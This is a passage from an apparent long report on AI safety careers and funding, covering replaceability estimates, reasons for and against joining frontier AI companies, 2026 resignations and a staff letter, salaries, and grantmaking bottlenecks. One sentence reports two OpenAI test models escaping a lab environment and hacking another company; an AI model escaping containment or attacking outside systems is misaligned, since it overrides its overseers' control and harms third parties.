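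How strongly inaction suggests insincerity depends on how many sincere believers would act. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a researcher sincerely believes in the danger, and that nobody switches careers without believing in it. If 90% of sincere believers switch, learning that this researcher hasn't switched should lower the chance to 9%. If only 5% switch, it should lower the chance only to 49%. People who infer insincerity from inaction are assuming something like the 90% figure.

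Evidence from other settings favours the second. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. It asked which companies they had applied to and, later, whether they objected to their work being used for purposes such as the military or the invasion of privacy. It asked those who had applied to a company whose record conflicted with their stated concerns to explain why. Common answers were that they wanted the money or that unethical employers were impossible to avoid. One respondent would "take an internship from Satan if it means I don't go homeless". Most respondents ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical and social issues.

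The survey's sample was small and not random, and none of the questions were about catastrophe. A student who dislikes military contracts isn't claiming that their employer might kill them, so someone who believes AI could cause extinction should have a stronger motive to act. Some students may also have exaggerated their concern, in which case the survey has the same problem it was meant to solve.

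The students who didn't go for help in Darley and Latané's 1968 experiment believed that somebody was in danger, and they were worried. When the experimenter came in, many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right.

I think the charge that they don't really believe in the danger is wrong about most researchers who work on something else, and stronger against people who are building the systems they say they fear. A computer vision researcher would have to upend their life to change fields and needs a reason to do so, whereas someone who trains frontier models needs a reason to continue. But even people at the frontier companies may believe in the danger and stay. Coxon, who left Anthropic, wrote that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according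 to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Someone may also believe in the danger enough to sign a statement about it but not enough to move to another city. We could learn more by making it easier to switch, for instance by paying researchers who say they accept the danger to spend six months on an alignment problem close to their own work, with a guaranteed job to return to. Many should accept if the difficulty of switching is holding them back, but few should if they never believed in the danger.

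## Choosing between an AI company and other employers

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini spent several months choosing between joining Anthropic, starting a nonprofit that several funders were interested in, and applying for a university post. He chose Anthropic, mainly because he studies the security of large models and thought he could achieve most in the near term at a company that trains them. He would not commit for more than a year because he thought the future was changing too fast.

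Most people worried about AI could choose among several kinds of employer. At a frontier AI company, they could do safety work or help make the models more capable. They could test the companies' models for an independent evaluator such as METR, work for a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or do research at a university. They could also take the best-paid job they can get and donate to safety work. Pay varies widely between these employers, but someone who mainly wants to reduce the danger should ask what would change if they took each job, which depends partly on who would otherwise do it.

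### Replaceability

Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, began with a simple analysis of replaceability, in which a person's effect is the difference between their work in a post and the work of whoever would have replaced them. He then argued that this leaves out the effects of the would-be replacement taking another job instead, which may displace someone else, who also has to find another job, and so on.

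If we follow the chain for one step, the difference an applicant makes by accepting a post is

Y − N + E − A

where Y is the value of the applicant's work in the post, N is the value of the next candidate's work there, E is the value of what the next candidate does elsewhere if the applicant takes the post, and A is the value of the applicant's own best alternative.

Suppose an AI company offers someone a job in safety research, and their best alternative is a job at an independent evaluator. The numbers in the table are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

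| | Strong next candidate | Weak next candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's work at the company (Y) | 100 | 100 |
| Next candidate's work at the company (N) | 90 | 40 |
| Next candidate's work elsewhere (E) | 30 | 10 |
| Applicant's work at the evaluator (A) | 60 | 60 |
| Difference made by joining the company | −20 | +10 |

If the next candidate is strong, the applicant should choose the evaluator. If they joined the company instead, it would gain only 10 and the next candidate would do 30 elsewhere, but the evaluator would lose 60. If the next candidate is weak, the company would gain 60 and the applicant should join it. Anyone who ignored replaceability would recommend the company in both cases, because the applicant would do more good there than at the evaluator (100 compared with 60).

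The alternative needs the same adjustment, which is easy to forget. If the evaluator could hire someone else whose work there would be worth 50, and who would otherwise do work worth 20, then the applicant's alternative is worth only 30 (60 − 50 + 20). Joining the company would now be better in both cases, by 10 and by 40.

Nobody knows these numbers for a real job. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) corrected an assumption early effective altruists often made, that the next candidate would be nearly as good. An employer might not find anyone else at the same salary. The person who gets the offer is usually the employer's first choice, and the second choice can be much worse. Even if the second choice is just as good, that person is free to do something useful elsewhere.

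This reasoning probably favours employers that struggle to compete for staff. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) points out that government institutes can't match the companies' pay. If a strong applicant turns an institute down, it may therefore have to hire a much weaker one. But 80,000 Hours also says that safety posts inside the companies can be very hard to fill, because they require a lot of skill and a thorough understanding of the risks. An applicant could ask an employer how long the post has been open and what will happen if they turn it down.

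### Would someone else build it anyway?

People who work on capabilities sometimes say that their work does no harm, because the company would otherwise hire someone else to do it. This argument leaves out what the next candidate does instead, which the formula includes. Suppose the applicant would do 100 units of harm in a capabilities job and the next candidate would do 90. If the next candidate would do no harm elsewhere, the applicant adds 10 units by taking the job. If the next candidate would join a rival AI company and do 80 units of harm there, the applicant adds 90 (10 + 80), nearly the full 100, because the industry has gained a researcher.

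The harm a person adds by taking a job at an AI company depends on whether the companies have a fixed number of posts between them. If they do, each displaced person displaces another until somebody leaves the industry, and the added harm is small. If the companies hire everyone who is good enough, nobody leaves and the added harm is larger. 80,000 Hours thinks the second case is closer to the truth, because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent. OpenAI's hiring plans for 2026 are also consistent with this.

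One anonymous adviser whom 80,000 Hours quotes defends taking a capabilities job for the experience. About 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS conference in 2021, so one more person increases the effort by only 1/6,000, while what that person learns could make them much more useful to AI safety later. But a small fraction of an enormous harm can still be large. 80,000 Hours made a similar point in 2015, that even if replaceability halves a person's true impact, half of a large harm is still large. A 5% chance of extinction is equivalent to 400 million deaths, and if that risk grew in proportion to the number of researchers, one more would add about 67,000 deaths in expectation (400 million / 6,000). That almost certainly overstates the harm, since much of what one more researcher does is bring the same risk forward.

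The argument that "someone else would do it" is weakest when it comes from people who start AI companies. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Elon Musk saying in June 2025 that advanced AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. An engineer who turns down a job can be replaced by the next candidate, but nobody was waiting to found Musk's company if he didn't.

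MacAskill (2014) argued in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* that replaceability can also be a reason to earn money and give it away. Someone who takes a job at a charity displaces a person who would have done similar work, while someone who takes a lucrative job and donates displaces a person who would probably have kept the money. The donor may also be able to pay for several charity workers, and can move the money if a better use for it turns up. MacAskill considered the objections that doing this in a morally controversial career causes harm and that people lose integrity by doing work they disapprove of.

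Both objections are strong when the lucrative job is at a frontier AI company, because the work may speed up development of the technology the donations are meant to make safe. An engineer at a bank doesn't have this problem, though the bank may pay less.

### The case for working inside

AI companies have the best resources for safety research. 80,000 Hours lists stronger models, more computing power, better infrastructure for experiments, more information and stronger collaborators. Some faults may exist only in the newest models, and outside researchers can't study a model that the company hasn't released. This is close to Carlini's reason for joining Anthropic, and it is probably the best argument for working at an AI company. Its strength depends on the project, since plenty of useful research needs only a model that anyone can download.

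Another argument for joining an AI company is that its policies can influence other companies. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a responsible scaling policy, which set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which created similar policies within about a year. Someone who helped write the first policy may therefore have affected all three companies. But a company can also weaken its own rules, and Anthropic has since removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it fails to control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *They’re playing with our lives* (2026).

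Employees have sometimes changed what a company does. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells staff at frontier companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It says that OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities obtained clarifications and commitments. Its other two examples from OpenAI, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, have left the company. Leung is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Working at OpenAI may have given them more influence, but they have used it from outside the company.

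OpenAI's employees used their power most dramatically to support the chief executive, Sam Altman, against the board. In autumn 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company fired Altman for alleged dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned and replaced the board. The following spring, several senior members of the "superalignment" team resigned over a lack of support. The team had reportedly not received the 20% of OpenAI's computing power that the company had publicly promised it, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. 80,000 Hours advises people not to make influence over a company's culture a big reason for joining. That seems right given this record, because a few safety researchers have much less leverage than several hundred employees who threaten to leave together.

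People also argue that if someone is going to build superhuman AI, it should be someone careful, and 80,000 Hours takes this argument seriously. A responsible company at the frontier could use its own models for safety research, warn others credibly when it finds a danger, and lobby for good laws. Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic even though he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc reports that Hubinger thinks Anthropic is "trying its best" but is not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence.

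The strength of this argument depends on the person's job. A careful alignment researcher may find a fault that a careless one would miss. A careful engineer who makes training more efficient has much less effect on safety, because executives decide how fast to go and what to release. That engineer helps only if the company behaves better than its rivals would, and if the extra work keeps it ahead of them without making everyone go faster. Both conditions might hold, but the engineer has to trust the company's leaders on the first and can't easily check the second.

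*Making Sense of the Death Race* argues that some of this is rationalisation. Some AI researchers, when asked why they are building something so dangerous, answer that China will otherwise do it first, but this was not the reason people gave when OpenAI began. The supplement adds that anyone who truly thought both outcomes were horrible would at least raise the idea of an international treaty. That criticism was fair in 2025 but is less fair now, because in July 2026 the head of Anthropic and senior scientists at its rivals signed a public request for an international effort to make a slowdown possible.

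### The case against

The main reason not to work at a frontier AI company is that the work may speed up the development of dangerous systems. 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs there speed up AI progress, including those in sales, fundraising and communications, because they make the company more successful. Safety research can also speed up progress by making models more useful, though 80,000 Hours guesses that much of it still reduces risk overall.

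Some people go further and think it is never acceptable to speed up AI while nobody has a plan to make it safe. They think a safety researcher has to show that their work does more than make the company's products easier to sell, and many of them would prefer to pause AI development. The reply is that a pause gives time for safety research, which somebody has to do. This is a good reply to people who want everyone to work on a pause, but it doesn't show that the research has to happen inside the companies.

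Working at an AI company may also change how people think. Managers and colleagues will tell a new employee about the company's good intentions. Most of them will be honest, but they all chose to work there and stayed. 80,000 Hours considers a complete reversal of someone's views unlikely, and colleagues may also persuade a newcomer with good arguments. After resigning from Anthropic, Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. This is one person's impression after four months at the company.

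AI companies can also use money to discourage criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that prevented them from criticising the company, or even from acknowledging that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry. Employees who own shares also have a reason to stay quiet, since a delayed product or a strict new law could cost them a lot of money. Financial rewards for staying, known as "golden handcuffs", make it harder to leave. Independent evaluators and governments may be wary of hiring someone who still owns shares in a company they oversee.

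A common reply is that employees can do good by donating their shares, and that a warning is more convincing from someone who would lose money if people acted on it. Whether the warning is more convincing depends on the audience, since sceptics often dismiss warnings from AI companies as marketing. Coxon answered that suspicion by pointing out that he no longer stood to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

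Owning shares doesn't stop every employee from speaking out. Hubinger agreed with Coxon in public while still working at Anthropic, and Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the world was "locked in a deadly race" towards an explosion in AI's abilities. But both were criticising a situation common to all the companies. Employees probably find it harder to say that their own employer has done something wrong, and outsiders can't count the criticisms that employees keep to themselves.

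### The letter and resignations of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* is the best evidence that concern is widespread inside the companies. The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and a later version lists 1,171. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of progress. Signatories include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company.

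The letter appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic responded with statements of support.

That support makes the letter weaker evidence of what employees would sacrifice, since signing can't have been very risky at Anthropic when the chief executive had signed too. The signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, but didn't promise to slow down, change jobs or do anything else themselves. They also gave no probability of extinction. A signatory might have thought the chance was 50%, or thought it was 1% and wanted the tools as a precaution.

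The signatories are a minority, though a large one for a public letter. Even if all 1,171 had worked at the four companies in Olson's tally, they would have made up less than 11% of the staff, and some worked at Meta or elsewhere. Many who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter or never seen it.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. He wrote that many of his former colleagues were "terrified" by the risks of the systems they were building. They felt trapped because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued.

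Benton chose METR because outsiders can't see what happens at the frontier. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and he doubted that politicians would restrain AI development under those conditions. He hoped to show that independent checks are possible, so that companies would have more reason to deal with the risks. He also wanted companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report serious incidents and near misses, and submit their safety plans to outside assessment. He thought that even keeping AI progress at its current speed could be a win, but that companies that agreed with each other to hold back would risk breaking competition law.

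Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. As Stanciuc explains, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, and that private companies shouldn't decide on their own whether to develop such systems. He didn't accuse either company of faking its safety work. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to lead companies to do so.

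Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree about the danger, but Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. Their jobs may explain much of this difference. Hubinger can think that AI might kill everyone and that his own work makes this less likely. Coxon was helping to make the models more capable, so his belief in the danger gave him a reason to stop. Benton, by contrast, already worked on safety and decided that he could do more from outside. In terms of the formula, he may have judged that METR's next candidate was much weaker than Anthropic's or, as his post emphasises, that his own work would be worth more at METR.

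Coxon's resignation probably mattered more for the publicity it drew than for the work he stopped doing, since Anthropic could hire someone else to continue it. Fortune reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited the warnings of AI builders when he promised a bill to pause AI development. The tenth researcher to resign this way will probably get much less attention.

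The letter and the resignations are good evidence that many people inside the companies, including some at the top, believe in the danger, but poor evidence of how many will leave. Two departures can't establish a rate among more than 11,000 employees, and the press is much more likely to report a resignation over safety than a researcher's decision to stay. A useful estimate would require records of everyone who left, why they left and what they did next.

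Even a wave of resignations might not produce more alignment researchers. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, so his resignation does not change the number of people working on safety. Benton's move does not either, unless Anthropic fills his old post.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours has probably published more advice on these choices than anyone else. It says of working at a frontier AI company that "it's complicated". It recommends some jobs in safety research, governance and information security to people who suit them, and considers these among the most useful jobs available. It advises against most other jobs at these companies unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly brings transformative AI closer, though it allows for exceptions.

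People who do join an AI company should keep savings and friends outside it, watch for changes in their role, and be ready to quit. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to apply for other jobs instead. It suggests employers outside the frontier companies, including government institutes in the US and UK, think tanks such as RAND, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, and university groups.

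Between 2023 and 2024, the organisation became more worried about the companies and revised its advice (Koehler, 2024). The review has had no major update since August 2024, so it doesn't cover the incidents and resignations of 2026. It also still describes Anthropic as having the best score from AI Lab Watch, a site that rated companies' safety practices. An applicant today would be better off with a newer source.

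Another reason for caution is a possible conflict of interest, which 80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that organisation, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The advice does not simply promote these companies, since it warns people away from most of their jobs and criticises OpenAI at length. But readers are entitled to know about the connection before relying on 80,000 Hours' judgement of which companies are responsible.

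80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Its website still covers global health, factory farming and climate change, but the emphasis has changed. The menu on its *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* page lists nine AI-focused career paths, from technical research to advocacy and grantmaking, ahead of eight others. Those eight include earning to give, which many early readers took to be the organisation's main message.

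Critics worry about what happens to people who follow such advice. Effective altruists at first seemed to say that good projects lacked money, and later that they lacked talent. *The career and the community* (2019) argued that the phrase "talent-constrained" was very misleading. Talented people, especially recent graduates with little experience, took it to mean that effective altruist organisations needed them, and became disillusioned when they failed to get jobs there. 80,000 Hours published a correction, but one of Trötzmüller's interviewees later made a similar complaint about AI safety.

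The objection doesn't show that AI is the wrong priority. A graduate who accepts every argument for working on alignment may still do better to work as a software engineer for three years first, particularly if the safety organisations they want to join mostly need people who can lead a project.

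## Pay and funding

A researcher can leave a frontier company for an independent evaluator only if the evaluator has money for the post and the researcher accepts the salary. Non-profits should offer more if engineers turn down their jobs because of pay, but they need more donors if they have more good applicants than they can afford to hire. In 2026 donors had more money for AI safety than the field could readily spend, but few employers could match what a successful AI company pays in shares.

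### What the jobs pay

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic commonly advertised salaries of about $300,000 to $500,000 for safety researchers, plus shares. Advertised salaries for capabilities researchers overlapped with these, so researchers could choose safety work inside a company without taking a large pay cut. A few top capabilities researchers could get far more. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

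Some funders pay engineers nearly as much in salary. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists vacancies at the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly supports work on existential risk from AI. The company offers engineers $250,000 to $350,000 and a product manager $100,000 to $150,000. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation, offers $160,000 to fellows who might work on alignment or interpretability. These jobs are at funders, so they are only a rough guide to pay at research non-profits.

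Governments and universities pay less. The UK's AI Security Institute advertised research posts at about £65,000 to £145,000 (under $200,000) in 2025. An American doctoral student on a National Science Foundation fellowship got $37,000 a year. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, said in an interview that government safety institutes had found it hard to keep staff (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

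The biggest difference is in shares. About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares to charity through a company scheme. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that these pledges total about $23 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company has 5,300 employees, so the average participant has pledged nearly $9 million. A few early employees probably account for much of this, and a new recruit can't expect anything like it. But the figure leaves out the shares that employees plan to keep.

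### Four years at a non-profit

Suppose an engineer can choose between a frontier company that pays $400,000 a year plus shares worth $400,000 a year at today's price, and a non-profit that pays $300,000 a year. The company's figures are invented, and the non-profit salary is the middle of SFF's range for engineers. The table shows how much the engineer would give up over four years, before tax, by choosing the non-profit.

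| Share price after joining | Company pay | Non-profit pay | Pay given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to zero | $1.6 million | $1.2 million | $0.4 million |
| Halves | $2.4 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Stays the same | $3.2 million | $1.2 million | $2.0 million |
| Doubles | $4.8 million | $1.2 million | $3.6 million |

The salary gap is the same in every row, and the rest of the pay gap depends on a share price that nobody can predict. A non-profit could close the salary gap with another $100,000 a year. Matching the shares would cost at least $400,000 more, which it would have to pay in cash.

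An engineer who already owns $5 million in shares can live comfortably on a non-profit salary, even though they would give up as much pay by leaving as anyone else. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some may feel free to leave once they can.

They may also decide to stay and donate. Anthropic matches pledged shares one-to-one for newer employees and three-to-one for those who have been there longer. If the engineer in the example gave away all $400,000 of each year's shares with a one-to-one match, charities would receive $800,000 a year. That would pay for two non-profit posts costing $400,000 each, including an office and computing. This strengthens the argument for earning to give only if non-profits lack money for posts they could otherwise fill.

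### Accepting less for work you value

People will often take lower pay for a job they like, and want more for one that is dangerous or dull. Economists call these differences compensating wage differentials. They are hard to measure because able people tend to get both better pay and more attractive work. Employers pay abler scientists more, so a simple comparison of salaries might wrongly suggest that they pay extra for interesting research.

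In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern asked biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts about all the jobs they had been offered, including the ones they refused. To rule out differences in ability, he compared offers made to the same person, some from employers that let scientists publish and follow their own research interests and some from employers that didn't. Offers with more scientific freedom paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less. This discount appeared only when he compared offers to the same person. His sample was small, and the jobs may have differed in other ways.

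A 25% discount would cut the engineer's salary from $400,000 to $300,000, which is the gap in the example. When shares are included, the engineer's pay falls from $800,000 to $300,000, a cut of more than 60%. Some people would accept even that, because preventing a catastrophe may matter more to them than publishing papers does. But a company that employs safety researchers offers the same sense of purpose without the pay cut, and often better models to study.

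The discount should also shrink as the field grows, because those who care most about the work join first. Suppose 50 engineers would work on alignment for $320,000 a year, and another 500, who care less about it, would require $600,000. Hiring the first 50 costs $16 million a year. Hiring all 550 at the same salary costs $330 million, so each of the extra 500 adds about $630,000 a year, including the raises for the first 50.

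Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) encourages the funder's grantees to budget for higher salaries so they can compete for the best people. Some donors may worry that higher pay will attract applicants who care mostly about money. Low pay does discourage such applicants, but it also discourages committed people with children or debts.

### Why capabilities work pays so well

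Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in *The Allocation of Talent* (1991) that the most talented people choose occupations where a little more ability brings in a lot more money and where they can keep much of it. These need not be the occupations where they do the most good. They found that countries with more engineering students tended to grow faster and countries with more law students tended to grow more slowly, though cross-country correlations like these can't establish the cause.

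Their theory fits AI well. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, an engineer who makes its training 1% more efficient saves it $100 million. The company can pay the engineer $5 million and keep the other $95 million. A researcher who lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten million can't charge the eight billion people who benefit. Murphy and his co-authors were mainly worried about people who get rich by taking wealth from others, whereas capabilities researchers make products that people want, so the comparison isn't exact. But in both cases pay depends on what an employer can collect, and donors or governments have to make up the difference if they want people to do other work.

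### Where the money comes from

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. The 13 funders in Manifund's digest gave about $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
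| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

The 2026 column is less reliable. Longview has taken down the page with its $200 million target, and Macroscopic's figure is an upper limit that also covers some other causes. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

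Coefficient puts its 2025 total at $351 million, which covers technical safety, security and building up the field. Manifund's higher figure adds up the public grants from two of Coefficient's funds. By either count, Coefficient provided well over half of the money. Funding is even more concentrated than these figures show, because Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, also provided $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round.

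Funding grew from $9 million to $570 million in the eight years to 2025, or nearly 70% a year, while technical staff grew by 20% to 30% a year. If a post costs $400,000 a year, the 2025 funding would have paid for about 1,400 people, not far above the 1,100 McAleese counted. The 2026 funding would pay for about 4,600, three times the roughly 1,500 implied by his growth rates. The comparison is rough, because grants also buy computing and may last several years, and AI companies pay their own safety staff. Still, a lack of money can hardly explain why the whole field is small, and attendees at the 2026 summit said much the same.

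Funding has not grown steadily. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched a fund meant to give away at least $100 million within a year, partly for AI safety. FTX went bankrupt that November, and Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud. The fund's staff resigned, some grantees never got money they had been promised, and the bankruptcy administrators asked others to return theirs. Other funders have only partly filled the gap, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*.

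Government programmes are mostly smaller. The UK gave the forerunner of its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023, and the institute now runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million. Not all of that money is public, because the fund's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, the research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control.

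Companies contribute mainly by employing people. If each of the 373 safety staff in Olson's tally cost $1 million a year, a round number assumed for illustration, those companies would spend about as much on safety as Coefficient gave in 2025. Companies also make some outside donations. The chip maker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years, and Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

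Philanthropic funding for AI safety is tiny compared with investment in AI. Generative AI companies raised $217.7 billion in the first half of 2026 (S&P Global, 2026), about 235 times what the 13 safety funders expected to give in an average six months of that year. Companies don't spend everything they raise in the same year, and they spend much of it on sales and on running models for customers. But even if only a tenth went to making models more capable, that would be more than 20 times the philanthropic money for safety.

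### How a grantmaker decides

Some grants begin with a grantmaker's idea rather than an application. Grantmakers go to conferences, publish calls for proposals and look for people who could start new organisations. For example, Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered this, and his advice and the grant persuaded it to go ahead.

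When a grantmaker receives a proposal, they have to judge whether the project would help if it succeeded and whether the applicants can carry it out. 80,000 Hours says that AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants, and less on calculation. They speak to people who have worked with the applicant, because applicants describe themselves favourably. They may fund only part of the plan, or promise more money if the project reaches certain milestones. Then they write up the case for whoever has to approve the grant.

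Coefficient has shortened this process. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute. Its largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

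BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, makes much smaller grants. It had made 1,276 by November 2026, averaging about $7,000. It offers up to $200,000 to people who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity full-time, and takes 12 days on average to decide. This support may matter more than the $160 million to someone who has a mortgage and is considering the move.

SFF asks a panel of part-time advisers to recommend grants, and its donors then decide which ones to fund. In its main 2026 round, SFF recommended $63 million in grants, more than twice the upper end of its estimate. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company behind the fund, said that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications recommended by its evaluators had gone unfunded.

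### Why money waits

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If it is right, each grantmaker would have to place $31 million to $62 million to spend the $1.85 billion expected for that year.

Luke Muehlhauser, who helps lead Coefficient's work on AI, says a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that most of that money would otherwise sit in an account for another year. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from inside Coefficient, says the organisation closed a call for proposals because staff needed the time to look for founders. Catherine Brewer, another Coefficient grantmaker, thinks a slower decision would probably have lost two researchers who had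 left a major AI company to start an organisation and had other job offers.

Most of this evidence comes from people who are trying to recruit grantmakers. A former employee of Coefficient, 80,000 Hours' largest funder, wrote the 80,000 Hours article. In September 2026 Coefficient said that it was "hiring aggressively" and that staff time was its main constraint. Five weeks later its careers page listed no vacancies. It may have just filled them, or it may recruit privately, but an outsider could not have applied for a specific job.

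A shortage of good projects would also leave money unspent. Favaloro, a technical grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), agreed that too few staff had held back its grants. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. Coefficient said in 2026 that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. More grantmakers would also help with a shortage of projects if they persuaded people to start organisations, but they can't create experienced research leaders in a month.

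Small projects can still lack money when large funders have plenty. A foundation may struggle to find enough $20 million projects while an independent researcher needs $30,000. A pilot called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications and distributed $1 million in 2026. Its reviewers endorsed 91 projects but it funded only 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it, though some may have found money elsewhere.

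When one funder provides most of the money, its limits affect the whole field. Coefficient doesn't expect to fund for-profit companies unless they are public benefit corporations, which commit to a social purpose as well as profit. Its main donors have also withdrawn from some causes its staff had been funding, and its public position prevents it from funding entire types of project. A grantmaker there who thinks such a project is excellent can only refer it to another funder. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funds much of SFF's giving, is more interested than most donors in restricting AI through speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. The people who ran the Long-Term Future Fund, an older source of small grants, closed it in August 2026, partly because its parent organisation made it hard to fund individuals, companies and work close to policy.

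### The expected flood

Berger told Smith that new AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He based this on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create about $370 billion in charitable assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion. American foundations often spend only about 5% of their assets a year, which would come to about $18.5 billion.

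The $40 billion is for all causes, not just AI safety. If 5% went to AI safety, the field would get an extra $2 billion a year, slightly more than the 13 funders expected to give in 2026. If 1% did, the extra $400 million would be less than Coefficient's planned increase between 2025 and 2026. Hundreds of people at the two companies care about AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours, but many of them also care about poverty and animal welfare. The first gifts from a $50 million commitment that Anthropic made in November went to Bay Area charities, including a food bank and a winter shelter.

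Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, after raising a record $81.3 billion. Canelakes describes three sources of giving. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a fund for public benefit. Employees have pledged $23 billion, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matching shares. The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the company describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

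Little of this can reach a charity soon. Most shareholders have to wait up to 180 days before selling, and the co-founders have to wait up to a year to sell some of their shares. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which give them tax relief immediately but have no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Anthropic has not said when its own fund will start to pay out.

Coefficient Giving wants organisations to be ready before the money arrives, because hiring takes time. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind* to find founders for ambitious AI safety organisations. It wants them to build AI equivalents of aviation's certification authorities and accident investigators. It offers $200,000 to $2 million to start, and more than $200 million for an organisation that is ready to expand. It thinks many of the best founders now work at frontier AI companies, so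 it is also trying to get them to leave, though it can replace only their salaries and not their future shares.

### Living off the companies' success
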